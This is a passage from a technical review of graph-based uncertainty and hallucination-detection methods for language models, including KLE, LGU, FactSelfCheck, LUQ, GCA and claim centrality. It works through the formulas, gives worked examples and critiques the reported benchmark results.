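The matrix K describes heat flowing along the edges. If one answer starts with a unit of heat, its row in K shows where that heat is after time t. KLE scales K so that its eigenvalues μ_k sum to 1, then computes the entropy −Σ μ_k log μ_k. Heat can't cross between unconnected groups, so answers with separate meanings produce several large eigenvalues and a high entropy, while a well-connected graph has one dominant eigenvalue and a low entropy.

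The result depends on the chosen value of t. At t = 0, no heat has moved, and the entropy is ln m even if all the answers agree. At t = 0.3, ten answers joined by edges of weight 1 still have an entropy of 1.30 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30. A positive value therefore doesn't by itself indicate disagreement, but KLE can rank questions well because sets of answers that disagree score higher.

Ten answers make 90 ordered pairs for the NLI model to check. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) replaces the NLI model with an embedding model, which processes each answer once, together with the question. The similarities between the vectors become the edge weights, and the rest of the calculation follows KLE. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes using the average cosine similarity over all pairs, without analyzing the graph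 further. One reason it gives is that a mutual entailment test treats two correct descriptions of heating ice as different in meaning, although their cosine similarity is 0.927. But as with the sotorasib codes, embeddings may place "1926" and "1929" as close together as two paraphrases.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models through Semantic Graph Density*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) measure the density of the same graph, weighting each edge by the probabilities of the answers so that likely answers have more influence. They prove that their score, Semantic Graph Density, generalizes Deg. With Llama3.1-8B, it beat the best competing method by 1.52% in AUROC on CoQA. On TriviaQA, it gained 1.22% in AUARC, the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of questions refused. Both gains are small, given that Li and colleagues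 chose to highlight them.

Two answers with low similarity may be unrelated or contradictory. "1998" and "October" can both be true of the same launch, while "1926" and "1929" exclude each other. Semantic Density, a separate method despite its name, partly distinguishes these cases. According to Liang and colleagues, it sets the distance between two answers to the probability of contradiction plus half the probability of the neutral label.

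### Arrows between answers

Averaging the two directions of entailment also hides which answer is more specific. Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep the directions separate in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*. Their method, D-UE, draws an arrow in each direction between every pair of answers and weights it by the probability of entailment in that direction. It then adds the answers' Jaccard similarity to each weight, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.

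The Laplacian in EigV requires a symmetric matrix, so D-UE uses the random-walk Laplacian,

L = I − D_out⁻¹ A.

Here A holds the weights of the arrows, and D_out holds the sum of each answer's outgoing weights. The product D_out⁻¹ A gives the probability of each step in a random walk along the arrows. D-UE then adds up the eigenvalues as EigV does.

D-UE accounts for the direction of entailment between two answers, but EigV doesn't. If shared words are ignored, D-UE is 1.5 when A certainly entails B and B does not entail A, and 1.33 when each entails the other with a probability of 0.5. EigV is 1.33 in both cases because the average weight is the same. But D-UE can't detect contradiction. The contradictory answers "1926" and "1929" score 2, and so do the compatible answers "1998" and "October", because neither pair has any entailment or shared words.

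Da and colleagues also rewrite vague answers before comparing them. In their example, a model is asked how many students became heroes. One sampled answer is "Three students became heroes", and another lists three names. Their measured similarity is near zero, although the two answers are compatible. A language model therefore uses the context to expand such answers into fuller claims, such as "The three named people are the students who became heroes." This can recover real agreement, but a careless rewrite could also add agreement that wasn't in the samples.

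### Combining implication and contradiction

Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU) records implication and contradiction separately. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, apply an NLI model to every ordered pair of answers and then calculate the score in these steps:

1. Answers that entail each other form clusters with probabilities p(c), as in semantic entropy.
2. If one cluster entails another but not vice versa, an arrow runs from the more specific cluster to the more general one. The clusters and arrows form the implication graph.
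3. A cluster that no other cluster entails is a root. The roots are the most specific answers in the sample.
4. Each root r pools its own probability with that of every cluster it entails, directly or through a chain of arrows. Several roots may entail the same general answer, so the method divides each pooled total by the sum over all roots to get p(r).
5. The implication graph entropy (IGE) is the entropy of this distribution, −Σ p(r) log p(r).
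6. The incompatibility score (InS) is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other. It is 0 if there is only one root.
7. The final score is LGU = (1 + InS) × IGE.

The graph has at least one root if the classifier's labels are logically consistent. Following the arrows backwards from any cluster leads to more specific answers, and the path can't return to its start because clusters that entail each other would already have merged.

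The incompatibility score can at most double the entropy. It counts pairs of roots without regard to their probabilities, so a contradiction between two rare answers counts as much as one between two common ones. Dong and colleagues also tried other formulas for the score. Weighting contradictions by the classifier's confidence worked about as well, but the Estrada index, which reflects the structure of the whole contradiction graph, raised the calibration error of Falcon-7b on one dataset from 0.07 to 0.46.

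One of their reasons for multiplying by (1 + InS) instead of adding InS is that addition would give a positive uncertainty score even when the model commits to a single root. But InS is already 0 in that case, so addition would give 0 too. The argument works better when one root has nearly all the probability and a contradicting root has the rest, because addition would then apply the full penalty, while multiplication keeps the score small.

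### Three sets of ten answers

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a theatre opened. The table compares semantic entropy and LGU for three invented sets of answers, using shares of the samples as probabilities.

| Answers (number of samples) | Semantic entropy | Roots and their pooled shares | IGE | InS | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1920s" (4), "1926" (3), "early 20th century" (3) | 1.09 | "1926": 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
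| "1920" (3), "1926" (4), "1929" (3) | 1.09 | "1920": 0.3, "1926": 0.4, "1929": 0.3 | 1.09 | 1 | 2.18 |
| "1920s" (8), "1926" (1), "1929" (1) | 0.64 | "1926": 0.5, "1929": 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.39 |

Semantic entropy can't distinguish the top two rows, because both have clusters of four, three and three. LGU distinguishes them because the answers in the top row are all compatible ("1926" entails "1920s", which entails "early 20th century"), while the three years in the middle row exclude one another.

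LGU reduces exactly to semantic entropy only if the implication graph has no arrows and the answers don't contradict each other. Dong and colleagues give only the first condition, but in the middle row there are no arrows among the three years and LGU is still twice the semantic entropy.

The score of 0 in the top row depends on the pooling step's premise that a vague answer supports every specific answer that entails it. Dong and colleagues argue that "1920s" isn't a rival to "1926", so its probability should go to the specific answers consistent with it. This is reasonable if the model has learned the year and its answers vary only in precision. But it may have learned only the decade and be guessing the year, and the samples can't distinguish these cases.

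An answer supports any broader answer it entails, so a sample that says "1926" also counts towards "1920s", but not the reverse. The support counts are therefore 1 for "early 20th century", 0.7 for "1920s" and only 0.3 for "1926". If the user sees "1926", an LGU of 0 is misleading, because LGU would also be 0 if all ten samples said "1926", or if nine said "1920s" and only one said "1926".

The bottom row shows the opposite error. All ten samples place the opening in the 1920s, so "1920s" has a support count of 1. Yet LGU is 1.39, the highest value possible with two roots, and the same as for five samples of "1926" and five of "1929". The eight vague answers support both years equally and cancel out. If the single "1929" sample were "1920s" instead, LGU would fall to 0.

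Under Dong and colleagues' definition of a root, each specific year is a separate root, because no other answer entails "1926" or "1929". They contradict this definition when they write that specific years that all imply "in the 1920s" collapse onto a single root and that the implication entropy stays low.

LGU thus measures whether the samples agree on the most specific answer. This works when a question requires a year, but when the decade is enough, LGU can flag an answer as uncertain because the samples disagree on the exact year.

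In the top and bottom rows, discarding the vague answers would give the same LGU as pooling them, because the top row has only one root and the two roots in the bottom row are equally common and get equal support from the vague answer. In other cases, pooling can change the result. If ten samples give "1920s" five times, "1926" once and "1931" four times, the shares of "1926" and "1931" are 0.2 and 0.8 without the vague answers, and 0.6 and 0.4 with pooling. Pooling better reflects here that most samples favour the 1920s, although it credits this to a year that only one sample named.

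### Results on four question sets

Dong and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (a reading comprehension benchmark), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and Natural Questions (NQ, from real searches). The models answered each question in one brief sentence. The researchers computed uncertainty scores from samples drawn at a temperature of 1, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether a separate low-temperature answer matched the reference. They didn't test long answers, which would first require extracting and matching claims.

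LGU's largest gain over semantic entropy was 7.1 points of AUROC, from 0.681 to 0.752, for Falcon-7b-instruct on NQ. KLE reached 0.732 there, so LGU led it by only 2 points. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 5 points on either side of each figure.

On TriviaQA, the differences between the methods are within noise. Averaged over the eight models, AUROC is 0.860 for semantic entropy and 0.868 for both KLE and LGU. Dong and colleagues say that LGU never does worse than semantic entropy, but their detailed results include at least four exceptions. Semantic entropy has a slightly higher AUROC for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13b and Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, and for Gemma-2-9b on BioASQ. These gaps are at most 0.4 points, too small to show that LGU is worse, but they don't support the claim that it never is.

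LGU had the best value in about half of 96 comparisons, which covered eight models, four datasets and three metrics (AUROC, AUARC and calibration error). Its average rank for AUROC was 1.54, compared with 1.63 for KLE and 3.08 for semantic entropy. The difference from KLE is larger for calibration error, where the average ranks are 2.13 and 2.88. To calculate this error, Dong and colleagues converted each method's scores to confidences between 0 and 1, using the method's lowest and highest scores in the test data. The calibration results therefore depend partly on how each method's scores are spread, and a deployed system would have to set the range in advance.

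LGU should help most where sampled answers often imply one another. The share of questions with at least one such implication averaged 64% on TriviaQA, 81% on BioASQ, 88% on NQ and 93% on SQuAD. Across combinations of model and dataset, this share correlated with LGU's gain in AUROC over semantic entropy (0.572). The gain was negligible where the share was below 50% and reached 7 points where it was above 70%. This fits the explanation that LGU benefits from logical structure, but the share accounts for only about a third of the variation in the gains. The datasets also differ in other ways. For example, semantic entropy did much worse on SQuAD than on TriviaQA, which left more room for improvement.

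A comparison of simplified versions tests the pooling premise more directly. "Roots only" ignores the vague answers and computes the entropy over the roots. IGE adds pooling, and LGU also adds the incompatibility score. The figures in this table are AUROC.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Roots only | IGE | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b-instruct, NQ | 0.681 | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
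| Falcon-7b-instruct, BioASQ | 0.678 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.726 |
| Falcon-7b, NQ | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.759 | 0.762 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, SQuAD | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.748 |

Pooling raises AUROC by 1.4 points in the first row and changes it by less than a point in the others, lowering it in two of them. Ignoring the vague answers accounts for more than half of the largest gain. The incompatibility score raises AUROC in all four rows, most clearly for Llama-2-7b-chat, where it adds 3.6 points. The confidence intervals are too wide to be certain about any single step, but these results give little reason to think that LGU works because it credits vague answers to specific ones.

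Dong and colleagues also give scores for individual questions. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Olympics, a model gave answers from "twice" to "Ten times". LGU was 3.42 and semantic entropy was 2.26, but the higher number alone doesn't show better detection, because LGU has a wider range. In another example, all the sampled answers named Apollo. LGU was 0, but KLE was 0.89, which they attribute to differences in wording. The kernel may be partly responsible, because they ran KLE with t = 0.3, and at that setting it can be positive even when all the answers agree completely.

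All of these graphs depend on the classifier's labels, so Dong and colleagues checked whether the labels were consistent. In 97.0% of 4,863 chains where the classifier found that A entails B and B entails C, it also found that A entails C. In 92.8% of 5,339 pairs where it found that A contradicts B, it also found that B contradicts A. LGU counts a contradiction found in either direction, so the remaining 7.2% still raise the incompatibility score.

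These checks measure consistency, not accuracy. A classifier that treated every pair of different years as compatible would make no asymmetric errors on those pairs, but LGU would miss every contradiction in the middle row of the theatre example. To test accuracy, people would have to label a sample of the pairs, as Kuhn and colleagues did for equivalence.

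## Counting how many samples support each fact

A long response makes many claims, so it can't be a single node in a graph of implications. The simplest structured way to score long text is to extract the facts from one response and score each fact separately, ignoring how they relate to one another. Each fact f gets an uncertainty U(f) = 1 − SC(f), where the support count SC(f) is the fraction of other samples that support f. If 17 of 20 other samples support a fact, its uncertainty is 0.15.

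Support can also be a matter of degree. Bouchard and colleagues average one of three quantities from an NLI model: the probability of entailment, 1 minus the probability of contradiction, or entailment as a share of entailment and contradiction together. The choice matters most when a sample doesn't mention the fact. Suppose the model gives such a sample a probability of 0.04 for entailment, 0.95 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. Its support is then 0.04, 0.99 or 0.80, depending on the formula.

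### Exact match, graph or raw text

FactSelfCheck, the method that Sawczyn and colleagues developed, represents facts as triples and has three ways of deciding whether a sample supports one:

- **Exact match** turns each sample into an answer graph and looks for the identical triple. This depends on the fixed vocabulary of names described earlier.
- **Judged graph** gives a language model the fact and the sample's graph, and asks whether the graph supports the fact. The model can accept a paraphrase or a fact that follows from several triples.
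- **Judged text** gives the model the fact and the sample's original text, so only the first response needs a graph.

The two judged variants score answers the way SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant does, so a sample that omits a fact counts against it. However, they ignore invalid answers instead of counting them as 0.5.

One of the test passages is a GPT-3 biography of the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić. Its first sentence produces these facts:

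| Fact in the response | Uncertainty | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 28 April 1988 | 1.00 | No, 1 February 1980 |
| Bosnian | 0.00 | Yes |
| Professional footballer | 0.20 | Yes |
| Midfielder | 0.55 | No, goalkeeper |
| Plays in the Bosnian Premier League | 0.45 | No |
| Plays for Željezničar | 0.85 | No, a former club |

SelfCheckGPT gives the whole sentence a score of 1.0, the maximum, so a reader can't tell that his nationality and occupation are correct.

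The example also shows that the count misses details lost in extraction. A later sentence says Hasagić made over 200 appearances for Željezničar, but the triple (Kenan Hasagić, team appearances, Željezničar) omits the number, so its score of 0.60 doesn't measure support for that number. The same sentence mentions a league title in 2008 and a cup in 2009. The extractor attached both years to the club instead of to the trophies, so a sample that swapped the years could still support every triple.

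### Is the second graph necessary?

Sawczyn and colleagues compared the three variants on two datasets with human labels for each sentence. The first, WikiBio, is the set of 238 GPT-3 passages from Manakul and colleagues. Sawczyn and colleagues built the second, FavaMultiSamples, from an existing dataset. It has 460 responses to more varied questions, with 20 new samples for each. About 73% of the sentences in WikiBio contain an error, compared with 22% in FavaMultiSamples.

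A sentence's score is either the maximum or the mean of its facts' scores. The table shows AUPRC out of 100, using the maximum for the three FactSelfCheck variants. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did the extraction and judging, and was also the model used in SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant.

| Method | WikiBio, false sentences | WikiBio, true sentences | FavaMultiSamples, false sentences | FavaMultiSamples, true sentences |
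|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.60 | 74.30 | 46.91 | 88.39 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 32.58 | 85.64 |
| Judged text | 92.45 | 65.55 | 42.80 | 86.15 |
| Judged graph | 91.82 | 64.64 | 40.63 | 85.01 |
| Exact match | 88.48 | 53.86 | 48.52 | 80.21 |
| Random | 72.96 | 27.04 | 21.70 | 78.30 |

Exact match is clearly the worst of the three variants on WikiBio, as one would expect if it misses paraphrases. But on FavaMultiSamples it has the best score for finding false sentences, ahead even of SelfCheckGPT. Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that the best variant depends on features of the dataset, such as how many facts a sentence contains and how often the responses use lists.

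This reversal may come from the way AUPRC treats ties, so it is not yet a good argument for building graphs of the samples. With the maximum, a single fact that matches no sample gives its sentence a score of 1. Exact matching fails often, so many sentences probably share this score. Sawczyn and colleagues warn that a method can get a high AUPRC by giving every sentence the same score. If the software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0, a constant score on FavaMultiSamples gets (1 + 0.217)/2, or about 61 out of 100, which is higher than any method in the table. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) report in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* that inflated values are not unusual.

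Other results fit this explanation. Taking the mean breaks many ties and lowers exact match from 48.52 to 36.16, slightly below judged text at 37.13. Exact match is also barely better than chance at finding true sentences. On FavaMultiSamples, the AUPRC for false sentences fell as the number of samples rose from 1 to 20, although more samples should provide better evidence. Fewer samples allow fewer distinct scores and therefore more ties. Sawczyn and colleagues attribute the fall partly to better calibration, but AUPRC depends only on how a method ranks the sentences, so calibration alone can't change it. Repeating the comparison with AUROC, which counts a tie as half a win, would show whether the lead is real.

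Comparing judged text with judged graph is a cleaner test of the second graph, because both use the same facts and the same judge. Judged text scores higher on both datasets, for true and false sentences, and with either the maximum or the mean. For false sentences, it leads by 0.6 to 2.2 points. These differences are small but consistent, so turning the samples into graphs seems to lose a little information without improving accuracy.

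Exact match needs far fewer calls to a language model than the other methods. A typical WikiBio passage has 8 sentences and about 23 distinct facts. With 20 samples, the number of calls after sampling is about 30 for exact match, 160 for SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, 470 for judged text and 490 for judged graph.

OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote some of the original responses in FavaMultiSamples, so Sawczyn and colleagues drew the new samples from a later version. Some of the disagreement between the samples and those responses may reflect differences between the two versions instead of uncertainty in either.

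### Scores for single facts

Sentence labels can't show whether a method identifies which fact in a sentence is wrong. Sawczyn and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check 5,488 facts from the WikiBio passages against the subjects' real Wikipedia biographies. To evaluate SelfCheckGPT on the same task for comparison, they gave each fact the average score of the sentences that contain it.

| Method | AUPRC for false facts |
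|---|---|
| Judged text | 93.41 |
| Judged graph | 92.25 |
| Exact match | 87.99 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 86.18 |
| Random | 65.79 |

SelfCheckGPT has a built-in disadvantage here because it gives all the facts in a sentence the same score unless they also appear elsewhere. Exact match can score those facts differently, but it outperforms SelfCheckGPT by less than 2 points.

When a threshold is used to classify facts as true or false, the main advantage of judged text over SelfCheckGPT is fewer false alarms. Judged text catches 3,530 of the 3,705 false facts, compared with 3,503 for SelfCheckGPT, and wrongly flags 832 of the 1,783 true facts, compared with 1,213. Because it still flags 47% of the true facts, it is a poor basis for deleting text automatically. Some of the measured errors may come from wrong labels, since GPT-4o marked a fact as false if the biography didn't support it, and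 a short biography leaves out many true facts.

### The sentence-level relative

LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) applies a similar count to sentences. An NLI model compares each sentence of a response with every other response, and the sentence's score for each comparison is entailment divided by the sum of entailment and contradiction. The confidence in a response is the average of these scores over its sentences and the other responses. The uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average confidence across all the responses.

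*LUQ* argues for measuring entailment instead of contradiction because a response can avoid contradicting a sentence by being irrelevant to it. However, its formula leaves out the neutral label, so the entailment and contradiction shares always add up to 1 and the choice between them has no effect. With the same classifier, a sentence's score is 1 minus its score in SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant. LUQ actually differs from SelfCheckGPT by averaging over all the responses instead of scoring only one. It therefore measures how uncertain the model is about a question, but doesn't identify the errors in a particular answer.

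Six language models wrote biographies in the experiments, which measured how each method's uncertainty scores correlated with FActScore. Good methods have strongly negative correlations. For GPT-3.5, the Pearson correlation was −0.71 for LUQ and −0.65 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant. The correlations for EigV and Deg, which compare whole answers, were only −0.30 and −0.22. Refusing the 15% of questions with the highest LUQ scores raised GPT-3.5's average FActScore from 68.3% to 75.0%.

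LUQ-Atomic replaces the sentences with atomic claims. This strengthened the correlation for all six models by 0.02 to 0.06, bringing it to −0.76 for GPT-3.5. The comparison may favour LUQ-Atomic, because ChatGPT split the text into claims for both LUQ-Atomic and FActScore. Bouchard and colleagues also found that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences. In their experiments, checking each claim against the full text of the samples worked as well as or better than more complex ways of scoring claims.

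### Using the scores to correct a response

A list of doubtful facts can also guide a rewrite. Sawczyn and colleagues gave GPT-4o the WikiBio passages and asked it to correct them from its own knowledge, with either no hints, a list of sentences that SelfCheckGPT had flagged, or a list of facts that the judged-text variant had flagged. GPT-4o then checked every corrected sentence against the real Wikipedia biography.

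| Hints | Factual sentences | Non-factual sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Flagged sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Flagged facts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Sawczyn and colleagues describe the gain from flagged facts as a 35.5% increase, which is about 8 percentage points in absolute terms. Nearly two thirds of the sentences are still wrong. It makes sense that flagging facts helps more than flagging whole sentences, because GPT-4o then doesn't have to work out which part of the sentence is wrong.

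The size of the gain is less certain. Sawczyn and colleagues chose the thresholds for flagging, 0.3 for facts and 0.75 for sentences, because these gave the highest F1 on the same dataset. Elsewhere in the paper they call tuning thresholds on this data methodologically incorrect. GPT-4o both made the corrections and judged them, although access to the biographies should have limited any bias towards its own answers. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can correct itself, because GPT-4o corrected passages that GPT-3, a much weaker model, wrote. *GraphEval* (2024) also corrects text triple by triple, but it finds the errors by comparing the triples with a source document.

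Another approach is to write a new response from the facts with the most support. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, sample ten biographies from a model, extract the facts from each and ask the same model whether the other nine support them. They discard facts with low support scores, remove near-duplicates by clustering and have the model write a new biography from the rest.

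This raised the share of correct facts from 53.2% to 67.7% with LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 63.1% to 73.1% with the 70B version. The new biographies were slightly shorter, but this doesn't explain the gain. With the smaller model, the average number of facts fell from 16.8 to 14.9, while the number of correct facts rose from about 8.9 to 10.1. Choosing the sample with the highest average endorsement gave 58.2% and 66.5%, so most of the benefit came from combining facts across samples.

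The quality of the judge affects how strict the filter has to be. The 7B model gave some false facts high endorsement, and its results kept improving up to the strictest threshold. The 70B model did best at a threshold of 0.8, because requiring full agreement left it with only about 11 facts to write from.

### Looking at the neighbouring facts

A support count scores each fact separately and lowers the score of facts that other samples happen to leave out. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024) try to solve both problems with a method called GCA (graph-based context-aware), described in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*. They illustrate the first problem with the sentence "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity". Einstein won the prize and proposed the theory, so each triple is true, but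 he didn't win the prize for that theory.

GCA first builds an answer graph for the response and for each of ten samples. A graph neural network then updates each entity's vector by mixing in the vectors of its neighbours, so that it also reflects the surrounding facts. To compare a triple with a sample, GCA looks for a triple with the same head and a similar relation. If the two tails are also similar, the score rises by 1. If the sample contains a similar tail in a triple that doesn't align, the score falls by 1. Otherwise, the score stays the same.

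This rule can miss direct contradictions. If the response dates an album to 1982 and a sample dates it to 1979, the heads and relations match but the tails may not, in which case the score stays the same as if the sample hadn't mentioned the date. The rule can also let "born in Paris" and "died in Paris" lower each other's scores, although both may be true. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that triples with different relations can both be correct, but they found such cases in only 1.9% of the data.

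To deal with omissions, GCA also asks the language model about each triple in three ways:

- It writes a question whose answer should be the head, adding other reliable facts to narrow down the possible answers.
- It hides the relation and asks the model to fill it in.
- It offers several versions of the triple with different tails and asks which are true.

The final score is a weighted sum of the share of matching answers for each task and the graph score, w₁S_h + w₂S_r + w₃S_t + w₄C.

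Fang and colleagues report that GCA had higher F1 and accuracy than six other methods on all their datasets. On PHD, a set of 300 encyclopedia-style articles by ChatGPT, GCA reached an F1 of 55.4, compared with 52.3 for the next best method. On WikiBio the figures were 90.7 and 85.7. But only 12 of the 238 WikiBio passages count as factual, so flagging every passage would beat GCA on both measures, with an F1 of 97.4 and an accuracy of 95.0%, compared with GCA's accuracy of 83.2%. In their test for errors like the Einstein sentence, GCA caught 86.3% of cases and the next best method 68.2%, but the test set contains only passages with such errors, so false alarms can't lower the score.

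Sawczyn and colleagues say they don't compare FactSelfCheck with GCA because Fang and colleagues tuned six parameters on their evaluation data. This count matches the four weights in GCA's final sum plus its two similarity thresholds. Fang and colleagues also chose the cutoff for flagging a passage that gave the best final result on each dataset. They did the same for competing methods that return a score, so this didn't favour GCA over those methods, but it makes all these results look better than they would on new data.

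Even without this objection, the graph seems to contribute little on PHD. Removing the graph comparison lowered F1 from 55.4 to 54.0, while removing the three questioning tasks lowered it to 38.1. On WikiBio, removing the graph comparison lowered the score by 3.6 points and removing the questions did not lower it at all, but WikiBio is a poor test of which part matters because flagging everything scores higher there than the full method.

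## A claim's position among all claims and answers

GCA compares a fact with its neighbours inside one answer graph. Jiang and colleagues instead put all the sampled responses and their claims into one claim-response graph and measure how central each claim is. Two claims with the same support count can get different scores, depending on which other claims appear alongside them.

### Building the graph

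The procedure has five steps:

1. The language model writes one response at temperature zero and several more at temperature 1, for a total of five or ten.
2. The same model splits five of these responses into atomic claims.
3. It merges the five lists. Starting with the first, it takes each further list in turn and adds only the claims that no claim already on the merged list entails.
4. For every pair of a response and a claim, the model answers yes or no to the question of whether the response supports the claim. Each yes becomes an edge.
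5. A standard graph algorithm computes the centrality of each claim, which serves as its confidence score.

The result of the third step depends on the order of the lists. If "The museum opened in 1998" comes first and "The museum opened in May 1998" comes later, both stay, because the first doesn't entail the second. In the reverse order, the vaguer claim disappears. The fourth step needs the most calls to the model. Subjects in the experiments averaged more than 20 claims, so ten responses require over 200 yes-or-no questions per subject.

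The simplest centrality is a node's degree, deg(v), which is its number of edges. The support count is a claim's degree divided by the number of responses, so it is a centrality score. It takes the least computation because, as Bouchard and colleagues point out, it doesn't require splitting the other responses into claims.

### Five centralities on one small graph

Closeness centrality measures how near a node is to all the others. The distance d(v, u) between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. In a connected graph with |V| nodes, the closeness of v is

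C(v) = (|V| − 1) / Σ d(v, u), summed over all other nodes u.

An invented example graph has four responses, r1 to r4, and five claims, a to e. Claim a appears in all four responses; b in r1, r2 and r3; c in r1 and r2; d only in r4; and e only in r1. Claims d and e both have a support count of 0.25.

Claim e is one step from r1, two steps from a, b and c, three from every other response, and four from d. These distances add up to 1 + 6 + 9 + 4 = 20, so the closeness of e is 8/20, or 0.40. Only r4 and a are within two steps of d. Its distances add up to 24, so its closeness is 8/24, or 0.33.

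| Claim | Support count | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| e | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a claim. No path can pass through a node with a single edge, so d, e and every other claim that appears in only one response get 0.

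Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. It scores e well above d because r1 contains the popular claims. PageRank, the random walk described earlier, scores d slightly above e because a walk leaving r4 can go to only two claims, while a walk leaving r1 can go to four.

If some responses share no claims with the rest, even indirectly, the graph splits into separate pieces and some distances are infinite. The usual correction is to compute closeness within each piece and lower it if the piece is small. Jiang and colleagues' printed formula has the size of the piece in the denominator, which would instead raise an isolated claim's score. This is probably a misprint, because they used the networkx library, whose closeness function applies the usual correction. *GRACE* (Yi, Minot and Lee, 2026) gives the fraction inverted, with the size of the piece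 in the numerator.

### What closeness rewards

In a set of biographies, at least one claim, such as the person's profession, will often appear in every response. Closeness then has a simple form. A claim is one step from each response that entails it and three steps from any other response. It is two steps from each claim with which it shares a response, and four steps from any other claim. With N responses and M claims,

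Σ d(v, u) = 3N + 4(M − 1) − 2(deg(v) + S(v)),

where S(v) is the number of other claims that share at least one response with v. N and M are the same for all claims in a graph, so closeness ranks them by deg(v) + S(v). In the example, this sum is 4 for e and 2 for d.

The second term can easily outweigh the first. With ten responses and forty claims, the degree is at most 10, but S can reach 39. A claim that appears in one long response with 20 other claims gets a sum of 21. A claim that appears in three short responses, with 8 other claims in total, gets only 11, although it has three times the support. Closeness can therefore change the ranking by support count as well as break ties in it.

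If a claim appears in only one response, S is the number of other claims in that response. Closeness therefore ranks all such claims by how many claims their response contains. Two such claims in the same response always tie, because that response is the only neighbour of each. More generally, no centrality score can separate claims that appear in exactly the same responses.

This raises the score of a false detail in an otherwise typical answer. Suppose one sample gives all the usual facts about a person but gets a date wrong, while another is short and mentions a true but little-known detail. The false date is in the position of e and the true detail in that of d, so the false date has the higher closeness. In the two responses about Robert Smith, the years 1982 and 1979 each appear with the same three claims. Both have a closeness of 0.43, so the score doesn't help identify the wrong one.

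S also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. The documentation of an open-source implementation, CVS Health's *Graph-Based Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)*, includes a merged list of 37 claims about Queen Suthida of Thailand. Separate entries state that her marriage occurred in 2019, that it was announced in May 2019 and that it was announced on 1 May 2019. Each adds to the S of the claims that appear with it, even though the three entries largely repeat one another.

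Closeness can also differ between subjects when the support count and S are the same. Suppose five responses contain ten claims each. For a well-known subject, nine claims appear in every response, and each response has one claim that appears in no other. For an obscure subject, only one claim appears in every response, and each response has nine that appear in no other. A claim that appears once has a support count of 0.2 and an S of 9 in both cases, but its closeness is 0.38 for the well-known subject and 0.29 for the obscure one. This difference could be useful, since a claim made only once is probably more likely to be false if the responses have little in common.

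A false claim that most samples repeat will still be central. Yi and colleagues therefore add trusted documents to the graph as extra nodes. They give more weight to edges between a claim and a document, and to edges between a response and a claim found in a document, and they treat heavier edges as shorter. A claim's closeness then reflects how near it is to trusted evidence as well as agreement among the model's samples.

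### Results on two sets of subjects

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores in 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. They sampled 100 people from FActScore's biography list and 100 subjects from PopQA, a dataset with many obscure entities. GPT-4-Turbo compared each claim with the subject's Wikipedia page and labelled it true, false or subjective, and the researchers discarded the subjective claims. This table shows the results for GPT-4 with ten responses.

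| Score | FActScore, AUROC | FActScore, AUPRC | PopQA, AUROC | PopQA, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support count | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.572 |
| Support count plus stated confidence | 0.838 | 0.701 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
| Betweenness | 0.780 | 0.683 | 0.738 | 0.566 |
| Eigenvector | 0.797 | 0.673 | 0.729 | 0.604 |
| PageRank | 0.801 | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.511 |
| Closeness | 0.855 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.693 |

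A random ranking of the PopQA claims has an AUPRC of 0.325, so roughly a third of the claims are probably false.

Closeness beat the support count in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and number of responses, by an average of 3.6 points of AUROC and 9.3 points of AUPRC. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality had a lower AUROC than the support count in all twelve, and PageRank did in ten. A more complex centrality measure is therefore not necessarily better, and the later comparison by Bouchard and colleagues did not reproduce even the advantage of closeness.

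Jiang and colleagues describe their average AUPRC gain of 6.8% as relative, but it appears to be absolute, because it matches the average difference in percentage points from the method in the second row.

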